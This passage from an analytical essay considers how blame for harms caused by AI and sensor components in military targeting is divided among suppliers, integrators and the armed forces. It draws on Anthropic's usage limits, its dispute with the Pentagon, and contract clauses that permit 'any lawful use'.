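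Anthropic's two limits would not have protected the school in Minab or the family in the tanker, because a person approved each target. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues consider the limits "quite minimal". They note the limits presumably allow mass surveillance of foreigners and might allow targeting software that seriously weakens human judgement without being fully autonomous.

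### Does a restriction reduce the supplier's share?

Like a warning, a use restriction reduces the supplier's share of the blame only if it addresses a real weakness and reaches the people who use the component. A ban on night use does almost nothing to reduce that share if the supplier's sales staff demonstrate the detector on night-time video. A restriction also doesn't excuse faults it doesn't cover, so the same ban would not help a supplier that hid its detector's failures with tankers in daylight.

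Suppliers often deal with an integrator rather than the army, which adds another point where a restriction can be lost. Anthropic's policy for military work applied to the platform partners that supplied Claude to the Pentagon. But an analyst might see a summary in Maven without knowing which model produced it or what the model's maker had forbidden.

A component can affect a chain that it is no longer part of. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. If code written with such a tool later mixed up two trucks under a bridge, a restriction on using the model in weapons might not apply.

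### What if the supplier learns of misuse?

A supplier's responsibility increases when it learns how its component is being used, because it then has a reason to object and a choice about whether to go on helping. Suppose a company sells an army a detector under a contract that restricts it to daylight use, then receives a support request with video shot at dusk. The company should tell the army's testers and, if nothing changes, withhold the next update. If it carries on as before, the restriction counts against it, because it shows that the company understood the danger.

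A supplier on a classified network may never receive such a request. Its ignorance is a fair excuse if it couldn't have learned more, but not if it preferred not to know. Before signing, a company can ask for reports of serious errors, security clearances for some of its staff, or a government office that reviews the logs and reports misuse. Claude Gov's monitoring software already produces risk scores, so a contract could require the Pentagon to send Anthropic a monthly summary of them without revealing any prompts. A company that never asks for anything like this is partly responsible for what it doesn't know.

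The Pentagon's conduct in the dispute makes it riskier for suppliers to ask how their products are used. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. It is unclear whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nonetheless listed the questioning among his reasons for treating the company as a risk. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. If suppliers conclude that they could lose business by asking questions, the armed forces will hear less about the weaknesses of what they buy.

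### Does "any lawful use" shift everything to the buyer?

An "any lawful use" clause lets the buyer choose the task, so the buyer has more responsibility for checking that the component can do it. If the army uses a model built for summarising documents to rank targets, the officials who approved that use should have tested the model for it first.

The supplier remains responsible for what it knew and did not disclose. The clause may widen its duty to warn, because a company that agrees to every lawful use can hardly say later that it never foresaw targeting. The supplier also can't excuse itself by saying that the army went beyond the agreed purpose. An engineer who knows that the model invents details in long summaries has the same reason to report it under either kind of contract.

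The clause does not change the state's liability under the law of war, and it does not permit every strike. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the strike was not a lawful use, and a supplier could say that the Pentagon had exceeded its licence. But Dorsey and colleagues ask who decides what the law means when the company and the armed forces disagree. In practice the Pentagon would interpret the clause, and it also holds the records that could prove a breach.

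The clause also makes the integrator's choices more important, because no supplier's limit will stop the integrator from using a model for a task it is unsuited to. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling analysts that the company's product "allows you to switch out models". Each switch calls for another joint test, and a contract that allows every lawful use should specify who runs it.
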